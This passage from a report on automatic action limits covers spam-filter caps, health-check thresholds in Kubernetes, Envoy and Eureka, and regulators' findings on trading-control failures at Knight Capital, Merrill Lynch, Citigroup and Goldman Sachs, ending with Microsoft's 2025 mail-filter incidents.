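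Hospital monitoring has a similar problem with many separate limits. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares the results of 41 hospitals treating acute heart conditions. Limits based on sampling error alone flagged several hospitals as outliers. Correcting for overdispersion widened the limits and left only two outliers, one worse than expected and one better. Nobody can tell from this comparison whether the other hospitals had no problem, because wider limits also hide real differences.

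When a slice of mail is very small, it can exceed a cap on the proportion of spam by chance. If a sender's domain delivers ten messages a day and 20% of its mail is spam, five or more of the ten will be spam on about 3% of days. A cap of 40% would therefore trip falsely about 12 times a year for that domain. Grouping small senders together or measuring them over a longer period would be better.

Caps set by provider can miss a fault that affects only some of each provider's mail. A fault limited to messages in Portuguese, for example, might raise each provider's share by just a few points and trip none of the caps. The team could add caps by language, but each new way of dividing the mail adds false trips. The most useful divisions probably follow the ways the filter can break, such as by model version or by the source of its reputation data.

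### What a trip proves

A tripped cap shows that the filter is marking an unusually large share of mail as spam, but doesn't show why. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) distinguishes label shift, a change in the proportions of the true classes (as when more spam arrives), from prediction shift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. A proportion cap detects only prediction shift, which can come from label shift or from a fault in the filter.

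How likely each cause is depends on how often it occurs and how often it trips the cap. Suppose the filter has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking on any day, and a broken filter trips the cap 90% of the time. Suppose also that a large spam wave has a daily chance of 1 in 200 and trips the cap 50% of the time. Both sets of figures are invented, although filters do break, as Microsoft's mail filter failures show. If nothing else trips the cap, then on any given day:

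- the chance of a trip from a broken filter is 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018
- the chance of a trip from a wave is 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025
- the chance that a trip comes from a broken filter is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0025), or about 42%.

So the filter is working correctly most times the cap trips, even though the cap catches 90% of broken filters. The cap would trip about three times in two years. An engineer who assumed that every trip was a fault and turned off the filter would usually be turning off a working filter during a spam wave.

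A higher cap makes each trip stronger evidence of a fault but misses more faults. If a cap of 65% tripped in 80% of filter faults and 20% of waves, the filter would be at fault in about 62% of trips, and the number of missed faults would double. The team can often judge a trip more accurately by considering what else happened that day. If engineers have just released a new model and 1 in 20 releases breaks the filter, the same calculation gives a 95% chance that a trip of the original cap is due to a fault. Returning to the earlier model would then be a sensible first step, even before anyone finds the cause.

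### Delivered mail as a second signal

The number of delivered messages distinguishes a spam wave from a broken filter much better than the share of mail marked as spam does. During a spam wave, the number hardly changes because people still send each other about as much mail as before. It falls when a broken filter marks legitimate messages as spam.

| Day | All mail | Marked as spam | Delivered | Share marked |
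|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 550,000 | 45% |
| Spam wave | 1,500,000 | 950,000 | 550,000 | 63% |
| Filter fault | 1,000,000 | 630,000 | 370,000 | 63% |
| Public holiday | 750,000 | 450,000 | 300,000 | 60% |

A holiday also reduces delivered mail, but total mail falls too, and the date is known in advance. In a real spam wave, the delivered count may rise slightly because the filter misses some of the extra spam.

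This signal can change the odds a great deal. Suppose delivered mail drops sharply in 95% of trips caused by a broken filter, but in only 2% of those caused by a spam wave. A trip with a sharp drop then has a 97% chance of being a filter fault, while a trip without one has about a 4% chance. The software already has both counts, so it can put them in the alert or use them to choose the fallback action. If delivered mail has fallen sharply, it can return to the earlier model. Otherwise, it can keep filtering while a person checks.

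Tracking delivered mail by slice, such as by provider, is also useful. In the provider fault, total delivered mail falls by 13%, from 550,000 to 480,000, which could be mistaken for a quiet day, but delivered mail from the affected provider falls from 80,000 to 10,000.

Neither the share nor the delivered count can reveal a filter that marks the right amount of mail but the wrong messages, so someone still has to check what the filter marked. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) analyses D3M, a method that looks for deterioration directly in a model's behaviour on unlabelled data. It needs fewer samples when the deterioration is worse and works better if the original model was accurate.

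### User corrections

Users provide labels when they move a message out of the spam folder or report spam that the filter missed. A fault that blocks legitimate mail should produce more moves out of the spam folder, while a wave of spam should produce more reports of missed spam.

This works even if few users respond. Suppose the filter normally misfiles 500 legitimate messages a day and users correct 1% of misfiled messages the same day. The team then sees about five such corrections a day. The provider fault adds 70,000 misfiled messages and about 700 corrections, an increase the team would easily notice.

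*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tests two ways of monitoring such labels. The software it studies reuses stored answers when a new question resembles an old one, and the labels record whether a borderline match would have been correct. On one company's customer-service messages, retraining had failed because the share of correct matches had changed since the training period. The first monitor splits new labels into eight blocks and compares the share of correct matches in each block with the training period's share. The second, a Page-Hinkley test, processes the labels one at a time, adds up their deviations from the old average and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. Neither gave a false alarm on another company's messages, where the share had stayed stable.

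That is encouraging, but the test used old data from only two companies. The first method also relies on sampling error, so on a million messages a day it would raise constant false alarms, just as a cap of 45.15% would. The method is better suited to a few hundred user corrections.

Corrections have other weaknesses. Users can't correct a message that the filter rejected before it reached any folder. APWG notes that mail filters sometimes block the phishing reports users send in. Spammers can also open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate, so corrections from old, active accounts deserve more weight.

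### Attackers who trip the cap on purpose

Attackers can use a proportion cap to turn off the filter. Suppose the filter stops marking mail when spam reaches 60% of the day's mail. An attacker can send 375,000 extra spam messages, which raises the day's spam from 450,000 to 825,000 messages, or 60% of all mail. After that, all mail goes to the inbox, including the phishing messages the attacker cares about. With 10,000 infected computers, each has to send only about 38 messages.

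One defence is to keep marking mail as spam unless the delivered count has also fallen. The flood adds spam without reducing legitimate mail, so it wouldn't meet this condition. The attacker would have to wait for legitimate mail to drop, as it does on a holiday, or find a way to reduce it, which is much harder than sending more spam.

A filter can also have a cap on the share of messages it marks as spam among mail from people the recipient has written to before. Strangers can't easily change that share, however much they send. If the share is normally 1%, a cap of 5% would trip quickly when a sender reputation table comes back empty. An attacker who has taken over many real accounts could still raise the share, and the cap wouldn't detect a fault that affects only new senders, so it should supplement the cap on all mail.

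The fallback action can also be less drastic than delivering everything. The filter can keep blocking messages that contain known malware or links to known phishing sites, since those checks don't depend on the model's score. Messages that it marked as spam based on the score alone would go to the inbox.

### Health checks in server software

Several widely used server programs apply similar limits to health checks. A health check finds machines that have stopped responding so that the software can move work away from them. But if most machines seem to fail at once, the problem may be the network or the check itself. Removing all of them would then cause an outage even though the machines were working.

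| Software | What it measures | Default limit | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Unhealthy machines in a zone | 55% or more | Moves work away more slowly, or stops |
| Envoy, ejection limit | Servers removed because of errors | 10% at most | Removes no more servers |
| Envoy, panic threshold | Servers available | Below 50% | Ignores health checks |
| Eureka | Expected heartbeats received | Below 85% | Stops removing servers |

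Kubernetes runs programs on clusters of machines called nodes, usually grouped into zones that can fail separately. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally evicts programs from at most one unreachable node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of a zone's nodes are unhealthy, the rate drops to one every 100 seconds, or to zero in clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. In a zone of 100 nodes, evicting programs from 54 unhealthy nodes would take nine minutes, but evicting them from 55 would take about an hour and a half, which gives a person time to intervene.

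The rule changes again if every node in a zone is unhealthy. Kubernetes then evicts at the normal rate, because operators use several zones so that work can move when one fails. If all nodes in all zones are unhealthy, Kubernetes evicts nothing, on the assumption that its own connection to them has failed. As with a tripped spam filter, the same reading calls for different responses depending on which cause is more likely. The rule can still produce the wrong response. If a power failure takes out 60% of a zone, the nodes really are down and the work should move quickly.

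Amazon's hosted version of Kubernetes is more cautious about evictions. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* says that the hosted version keeps the 55% threshold but treats every cluster of up to 100,000 nodes as small, so it cancels evictions that standard Kubernetes would only slow down. Programs on a disconnected node usually keep running, so an unnecessary eviction starts duplicates on other nodes.

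The AWS page also reports some gaps that would apply to mail filters. Nodes without a zone label all count as one zone, so an operator who forgets the labels loses the separate limits. In clusters of three nodes or fewer, evictions go ahead even when most nodes are unreachable. In AWS's tests, Kubernetes occasionally evicted programs from one node even though most of the zone was down, because it had marked that node for eviction before the zone reached the 55% threshold and crossing it didn't cancel the mark. A mail filter has the same problem if its cap only stops new messages from going to spam, because someone still has to release the ones already there.

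Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, by default ejects a server for 30 seconds after five consecutive errors, and for longer if the errors return. Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* sets the maximum at 10% of a group's servers. An option to eject at least one server regardless of this limit is now off by default. Under these rules, Envoy shouldn't eject any server from a group of five, because one server is 20% of the group. Before Envoy compares servers' success rates, at least five servers must each have handled 100 requests in the measuring interval, which is ten seconds by default.

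The second limit covers servers that are unavailable for any reason. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that if fewer than half the servers are available and backup groups can't take the traffic, Envoy ignores the health checks. It then sends requests either to all servers or to none, depending on the configuration. Sending them to all servers spreads the load, so some requests can succeed if many servers are still partly working. If Envoy sends them to none, every request fails, but this protects servers that would collapse under the load.

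This behaviour surprises people often enough that Envoy's official FAQ has an entry for it, *I setup health checking*. In the mailing-list post *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, Lazovskiy (2023) asked why Envoy kept sending traffic to servers that had failed their checks in a group made up of a main database server and its standbys. The reply attributed this to the panic threshold and recommended setting it to zero, which disables it. If only the main server is supposed to pass the check, a group with two standbys is always at 33% availability, so the limit is permanently tripped. The default threshold suits groups in which most servers are normally healthy.

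Eureka, Netflix's directory of running services, removes a server from its list if no heartbeat arrives for 90 seconds. Its self-preservation mode stops these removals when too few heartbeats arrive overall. Spring's *Configuration Properties* lists the mode as on by default, with a threshold of 0.85. According to DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation*, each server sends two heartbeats a minute, so Eureka expects at least 2 × N × 0.85 a minute from N servers. With 100 servers, that is 170. If 20 stop responding, only 160 arrive, and Eureka stops removing servers.

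In the DZone article, Fahim Farook found that the mode usually came on because a few servers had died, not because of a network problem. It lasts until the servers return or the network recovers, and other servers that fail in the meantime stay on the list. Farook recommends turning it off unless network problems are common, but acknowledges that most people advise leaving it on.

The size of the system may explain part of this disagreement. With six servers, Eureka's minimum is 10.2 heartbeats a minute, and losing one server leaves only 10. One ordinary failure therefore trips the limit in any directory of six servers or fewer. In a directory of 1,000, more than 150 would have to stop responding at once, which is much more likely to have a shared cause, such as a network fault.

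## Regulators' findings on automated trading

Public information about the limits in Kubernetes, Envoy and Eureka consists mostly of default settings and users' questions. The limits in securities trading are documented in much more detail, probably more than any other kind of action limit. American law requires brokers to set such limits, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can investigate when they fail. Its published orders describe which limits a company had, how high they were and what the staff did while the fault continued. British regulators publish similar notices.

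### What the rules require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange. The rule came six months after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US stocks briefly lost $1 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

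Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reprints the text. A broker needs controls that are reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because they duplicate others or exceed a limit on price or size, either singly or over a short period.

The first of these is a budget cap. The second can include a rate cap, though the rule doesn't name one. The broker must control the limits itself, describe them in writing and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that the limits comply with the rule.

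The rule sets no numerical thresholds. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff say that a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. Software has to apply the limits before an order leaves the broker. The staff reject "chase and cancel", in which the software lets an excessive order out and immediately tries to cancel it. A broker may change a capital threshold after it trips, provided that it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. A broker that trades on several exchanges can give each one a separate limit, as long as these add up to the overall limit, in the same way that a cap can be divided among ten bidding workers.

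The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whereas the American rule covers every order, including those a trader types in. RTS 6 is more specific about rates. Firms must cap the value and volume of each order, and the number of messages they send to submit, change or cancel orders. They must also count how many times a strategy repeats and have the trading system shut off automatically after a set number. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the British copy of a companion regulation, requires exchanges to limit the number of orders each member sends per second.

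RTS 6 also lets firms set the numbers. Its shut-off requirement is stricter than the American rule, which only requires software to reject excessive orders and so lets a faulty program continue at the capped rate. Both rules also address the problem that a limiter can let a program exceed its limit if it counts actions only after they finish. The American rule requires software to reject any order that would exceed the threshold, and RTS 6 requires firms to count an order as soon as they send it.

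Most of the systems in the following cases did not use machine learning. Knight Capital's router ran obsolete code, a Citigroup trader typed a number in the wrong box, and Goldman Sachs had configured its software wrongly. This makes little difference to a limiter, which counts orders or dollars whatever produced them. The cases are useful evidence on whether a limit is connected to a stop, whether it covers the right quantity and whether people can switch it off. They are less useful for setting the cap on a spam filter, because they all involve sudden faults rather than a model that slowly gets worse. Trading also has advantages over mail filtering, since every order has a price and exchanges can cancel some trades that were clearly mistakes.

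### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router lost the company more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with this flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

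Power Peg originally had its own limit, a counter that tracked the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped Power Peg when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counter to an earlier part of the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, the eighth server kept sending orders even after a customer's order was complete. This is a good reason to keep an action limit outside the system it controls, since engineers can accidentally disable a built-in limit while changing something else.

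Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74.

Knight had a limit that could have caught this. The unmatched trades went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any software that could stop orders. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing on a monitoring tool called PMON. The tool did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position came from.

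The SEC's figures are enough to estimate how soon a linked limit would have tripped. The long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily for 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed $2 million after 0.8 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for looser limits. Its last column assumes that the loss would have been proportional to the position.

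| Limit on the account | Time to trip | Share of the final position | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 0.03% | $0.14 million |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | 0.3% | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | 3% | $14 million |
| $2 billion | 13.5 minutes | 30% | $138 million |

These times also assume that the account was empty at the start, that all the unwanted trades went through it and that the limiter saw each trade immediately. The pace was probably slower at first, because only one server was faulty then. At a tenth of the average pace, the $2 million limit would have tripped after eight seconds. The loss estimates for the smaller positions are probably too high, since Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

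An automatic stop at $2 million would have halted trading when nothing was wrong if the account often held more than that. The SEC doesn't report how much the account held on a normal day. But Knight could have set the limit at $200 million and still avoided about 97% of the loss.

It is less clear what the limit on the account should have stopped. Several systems fed the account, so reaching the limit would not have identified the router as the source. To be safe, Knight would have had to stop every system that used the account, perhaps halting much of its normal business. A limit on the router itself would have been more precise. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The 212 customer orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. If the router had stopped at 1,000 trades per customer order, it could have made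 at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number.

Knight also had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count open orders. Certain strategies in one group had an automatic shutdown that stopped trading when results went past a limit, so the company knew how to build such a control, but it had not applied one to the router.

Knight's computers detected the fault before the bad trades began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the cause afterwards.

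The engineers who responded then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. They reasonably suspected that code because the trouble had started just after a release, but the old code was at fault, so all eight servers could now start Power Peg. Knight had no procedure for when its technical staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected the router first, the loss would have stopped growing whatever the cause, and they could have tested their guess safely.

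Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

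### Merrill Lynch's high limits

Merrill Lynch's limits blocked only extremely large orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading without being blocked. Some trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

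The SEC found that erroneous orders from Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Shares in Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys each fell by 99% and then recovered within seconds. Google's shares lost nearly 3% in less than a second. Merrill paid a penalty of $12.5 million, then the largest under the SEC's market access rule.

The advice of Sculley and colleagues to keep limits broad suits faults that cause many small actions, as with the runaway bidder. It suits limits on order size less well, because one faulty order can do all its damage at once, so every increase in the limit adds directly to the worst possible loss.

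A fixed share limit also suits some stocks much better than others. An order for 50,000 shares would be trivial in a company that trades 50 million a day, but it is 63% of a day's trading in the stock from the SEC's example. Some brokers instead set the limit as a percentage of average daily volume. Citigroup used 95% for some of its orders, which would make the limit for this stock about 75,000 shares.

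In its account, the SEC doesn't explain how Merrill arrived at 5 million or report how many legitimate orders the lower limits later blocked. Without the number of blocked orders, readers can't tell whether 50,000 was a good choice. But a company can detect a useless limit before an accident by working out what kind of order would trip it and asking whether an ordinary mistake could be that large.

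### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London business had far more limits than Knight, and several of them worked. On May 2, 2022, a trader there who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

Two regulators investigated and each published a *Final Notice* (2024): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. Together the notices describe the basket's path through each of Citigroup's systems.

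The first check failed because of missing data. The trader looked at a field that normally shows the total value, but the software couldn't get the price of the index and used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m., the software displayed 711 warnings in a single window. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and 646 were soft warnings. The window had one button to cancel everything and another to override all of the soft warnings. The trader pressed the override button without scrolling down. Another window then showed the value of the remaining orders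 as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket. The limit tripped, but because the index price was missing, it produced only a warning that the software couldn't find the total, at the bottom of the list. The missing data had weakened both the trader's check and the limit that should have caught a mistake in it. A limiter that can't calculate the quantity it limits should block the action, at least when the action is as easy to delay as this sale.

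Citigroup's traders were probably used to dismissing this window. After an incident in November 2020, a trader told the company that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviews that year also found that managers in the share-trading business didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft limits, so nobody could notice that the warnings had stopped working.

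The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. They cancelled any order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 of the 349 orders and let the other 291 through. No hard block covered the basket as a whole, and limits on individual stocks are a poor substitute for one. A basket of 349 stocks at up to $2 billion each could have reached $698 billion and still passed the value limit. Citigroup later lowered the limit to $250 million per stock, which would still allow a basket worth $87 billion.

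Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. That was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, so it would hardly have interfered with normal business, but the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident.

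The FCA identified another block that would have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup already blocked orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only if they bypassed its trading algorithms. This basket went through an algorithm, where the only volume limit was a soft one at 30%.

### Reconciling the two UK accounts

The two notices give different impressions of how much Citigroup's controls stopped, but their figures agree once the orders are counted at each stage. The Prudential Regulation Authority emphasises that $196 billion of orders reached CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which means that $248 billion did not. The FCA states that controls held back $255 billion and let $189 billion through.

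| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The difference is the seven orders worth $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected because data were missing and some markets were closed for a holiday, not because the orders were too large. The lower figure of $248 billion, or 56% of the basket, is therefore a better measure of what the size limits achieved. Near the end of the table, subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares sold, though it could also come from rounding.

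The algorithm was supposed to spread the sale over the whole day, which gave the other controls time to act. Most of the suspensions came from a rate cap, which limited how fast orders could generate messages. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 234 alerts from it. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by 15%, but it stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident, when it returned the threshold to 5% within four days. Google's datacenter overrides avoid this problem by expiring automatically.

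### Alerts that reached nobody in time

The suspensions and warnings should have brought in people who could cancel the whole basket. Within six seconds of the orders' arrival, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because they all exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave. Eight minutes before the trader's warnings appeared, it had handed over to a team that usually monitored orders from outside clients. The covering team did not escalate any of the alerts. As European share prices fell, it phoned trading desks and searched the news to find out why, without realising that Citigroup was involved.

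A third team monitored for disorderly markets through a separate system, which filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team saw only eight, so the problem looked far smaller than it was. The team emailed the covering team at 9:31, 20 minutes after the sale had ended, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a colleague's work. A risk report that should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, and the figure was rising quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and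 paid fines of about £62 million to the two regulators.

The missed alerts show that more alerts don't necessarily give better protection. A single message that a desk had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to misunderstand than 284 messages about orders over $25 million. The monitoring system had the data for such a message, since it showed that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader. Combining related trips into one alert, as suggested for spam campaigns that hit many slices, would also have helped.

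### Limits that fail silently

The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes earlier incidents at Citigroup, including one from May 2021. The company's engineers had been asked to turn off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the control against duplicate orders and checks on price and volume. About four months later, an algorithm began sending orders for one stock at around 600 a second.

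The team monitoring the algorithm did not notice the problem because the control that should have alerted them was off. The stock exchange noticed it at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by 2:45. By then the algorithm had created 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, that takes about half an hour, so the algorithm had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

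A limit that has stopped working looks the same as one that no order has breached, so the only reliable way to tell them apart is to test the limit regularly, for instance by sending it a harmless batch of artificial orders that should trip it. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised this because such tests can't reveal gaps between systems, and the May 2021 bug arose when engineers relied on one system to do another's checks.

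Limits can also change gradually without a software bug. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. Only 31 were increases, but none had the approval that company policy required. The traders didn't know they needed it.

In another incident, in May 2018, a limit worked but the response to it caused a loss. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the day's closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it into two smaller orders and resubmitted them, and the first went through just before the close. With no matching sale, it pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price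 fell back the next morning. If two actions are safe only when they happen together, a limit that blocks one should block the other, and its alert should mention both.

### Goldman Sachs and the lifted blocks

At Goldman Sachs, a rate cap tripped correctly, but an employee switched it off. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error turned some of Goldman's internal options orders into real ones, all priced at $1. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that these orders were supposed to stay inside the company until they matched a customer's order. Instead, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, most of them before the market opened.

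Goldman had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing options messages when their rate passed a set level. According to the SEC (2015), an employee lifted several of these blocks. This happened repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward, according to SEC Actions. About 1.5 million options contracts then traded within minutes. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, and the final loss was about $38 million.

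The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the company's trading systems. ThinkAdvisor reports that nobody had told the unit about the new system Goldman had installed the day before, and that the employee lifted the blocks without authorisation from the options traders. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the employee believed he had the authority, and no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policy on the circuit breakers and that staff did not fully understand it.

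Without knowing about the new system, the employee may well have assumed that the limit first tripped because the morning was busy. But when a limit trips again soon after someone has lifted it, a fault is more likely, and the next override should be harder. The software could require a second person's approval, or ask the team that owns the trading system to confirm that the orders are real. It could also show a sample of the blocked orders. Thousands of options orders all priced at $1 would have been hard to mistake for normal trading.

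The SEC also criticised Goldman for using much wider price limits before the market opened than during the day. It said that limits similar to the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders. Similarly, Knight's main price control did not cover orders that arrived before the opening. Operators may have good reasons to loosen limits at quiet times, such as unreliable prices, but fewer people may be watching then.

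Goldman also calculated its capital usage only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders if usage passed its threshold, a failing unrelated to the incident. At the average pace of Knight's accident, a company could build up $4.4 billion of unwanted positions between calculations.

### Hindsight and missing successes

Some engineers doubt that these orders explain accidents. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, argues that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with a rule, so it lists what people failed to do without explaining why their actions made sense to them at the time. He also sees outcome bias in words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed", because controls that would have passed as adequate the day before an accident are judged inadequate after it.

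Allspaw's objection is strongest where the SEC judges what people noticed. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by making the 97 emails part of its monitoring. Allspaw asks whether the staff had received such messages before and whether they had reason to trust them. If similar emails arrived most mornings and meant nothing, it was normal to ignore them, and the fact that there were 97 matters little. Almost any outage has warning signs that look obvious afterwards. He also points out that engineers who see trouble after a release will naturally try to go back to the previous version.

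Allspaw's argument has less force against the findings about limits, because whether Knight had linked its $2 million limit to a stop doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. A commenter on his post, JC, replies that the SEC had demanded such controls years before the accident. Allspaw answers that the rule is far from exact, because ten trading companies would give ten different answers about which threshold is appropriate. That is a fair criticism of the rule, and it applies to Merrill, where the dispute was about the threshold. But at Knight, any limit between $2 million and $200 million would have prevented at least 97% of the loss if it had stopped the router.

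The Citigroup findings also rest partly on what was known beforehand. The New York desk had for nine years used the block that was missing in this case, so people in the same company had already judged it worthwhile. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also written to companies in August 2020 about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

The estimate that Knight's limit would have tripped in about a second depends on knowing in hindsight which account to watch. A company that wanted the same protection in advance would need limits on all its accounts and would have to accept the false trips from each. Richard Cook, another commenter on Allspaw's post, adds that in laboratory studies, warning people about hindsight bias doesn't remove it. A company's own investigation would therefore have the bias too.

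Selection bias is a bigger problem for judging how well limits work in general. Regulators investigate accidents, so a limit that stops a fault in its first second rarely gets into the public record. If limits stopped 99 of every 100 faults, regulators' published findings would still be almost entirely about the one that got through. The successes that are recorded appear because something else failed. Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of mistaken orders, and the public knows this only because other orders got through. If Citigroup had applied its New York limit in London, the regulator would probably not have published a notice.

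The number of cases is also small. In September 2016, nearly six years after adopting the rule, the SEC listed five other companies as examples of its enforcement, with penalties from $2.44 million to $12 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes the Citigroup case as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its rules on algorithmic trading. All four cases described here ended in settlements, so no court tested the findings. Knight, Goldman and Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings against them, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA (2024).

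These records can show that a type of failure happens, such as a limit that is not linked to a stop, but not how often. They also contain almost no information about the drawbacks of limits. None of the four cases includes a count of false trips or of legitimate orders that a limit blocked, and a company would need those counts to choose between a tight limit and a loose one.

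## Incident reports from mail filters and cloud services

Companies that run mail filters and cloud services usually investigate their own failures and choose what to publish. Their reports are much shorter than the regulators' orders and seldom mention which action limits were in place. However, they cover two kinds of failure that the trading cases don't: learned models that misjudged their input, and limits that caused outages.

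### Microsoft's filter failures in 2025 and 2026

A machine-learning model caused Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, to block legitimate mail twice in the spring of 2025. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the first failure lasted 50 hours, from 9:04 a.m. UTC on April 22 to 11:04 a.m. on April 24. It mainly affected messages with links to Adobe's websites. Microsoft explained that these messages resembled ones used in spam attacks.

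About 37 hours later, the filter started quarantining messages from Gmail accounts. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), which relays Microsoft's notices, gives the start as 9 a.m. on April 26 in Japan (still April 25 in America). The incident was still open five days later. On May 1, Microsoft reported that it had returned the model to the previous working version, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). Until then, administrators could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through. It isn't clear whether the same model caused both problems.

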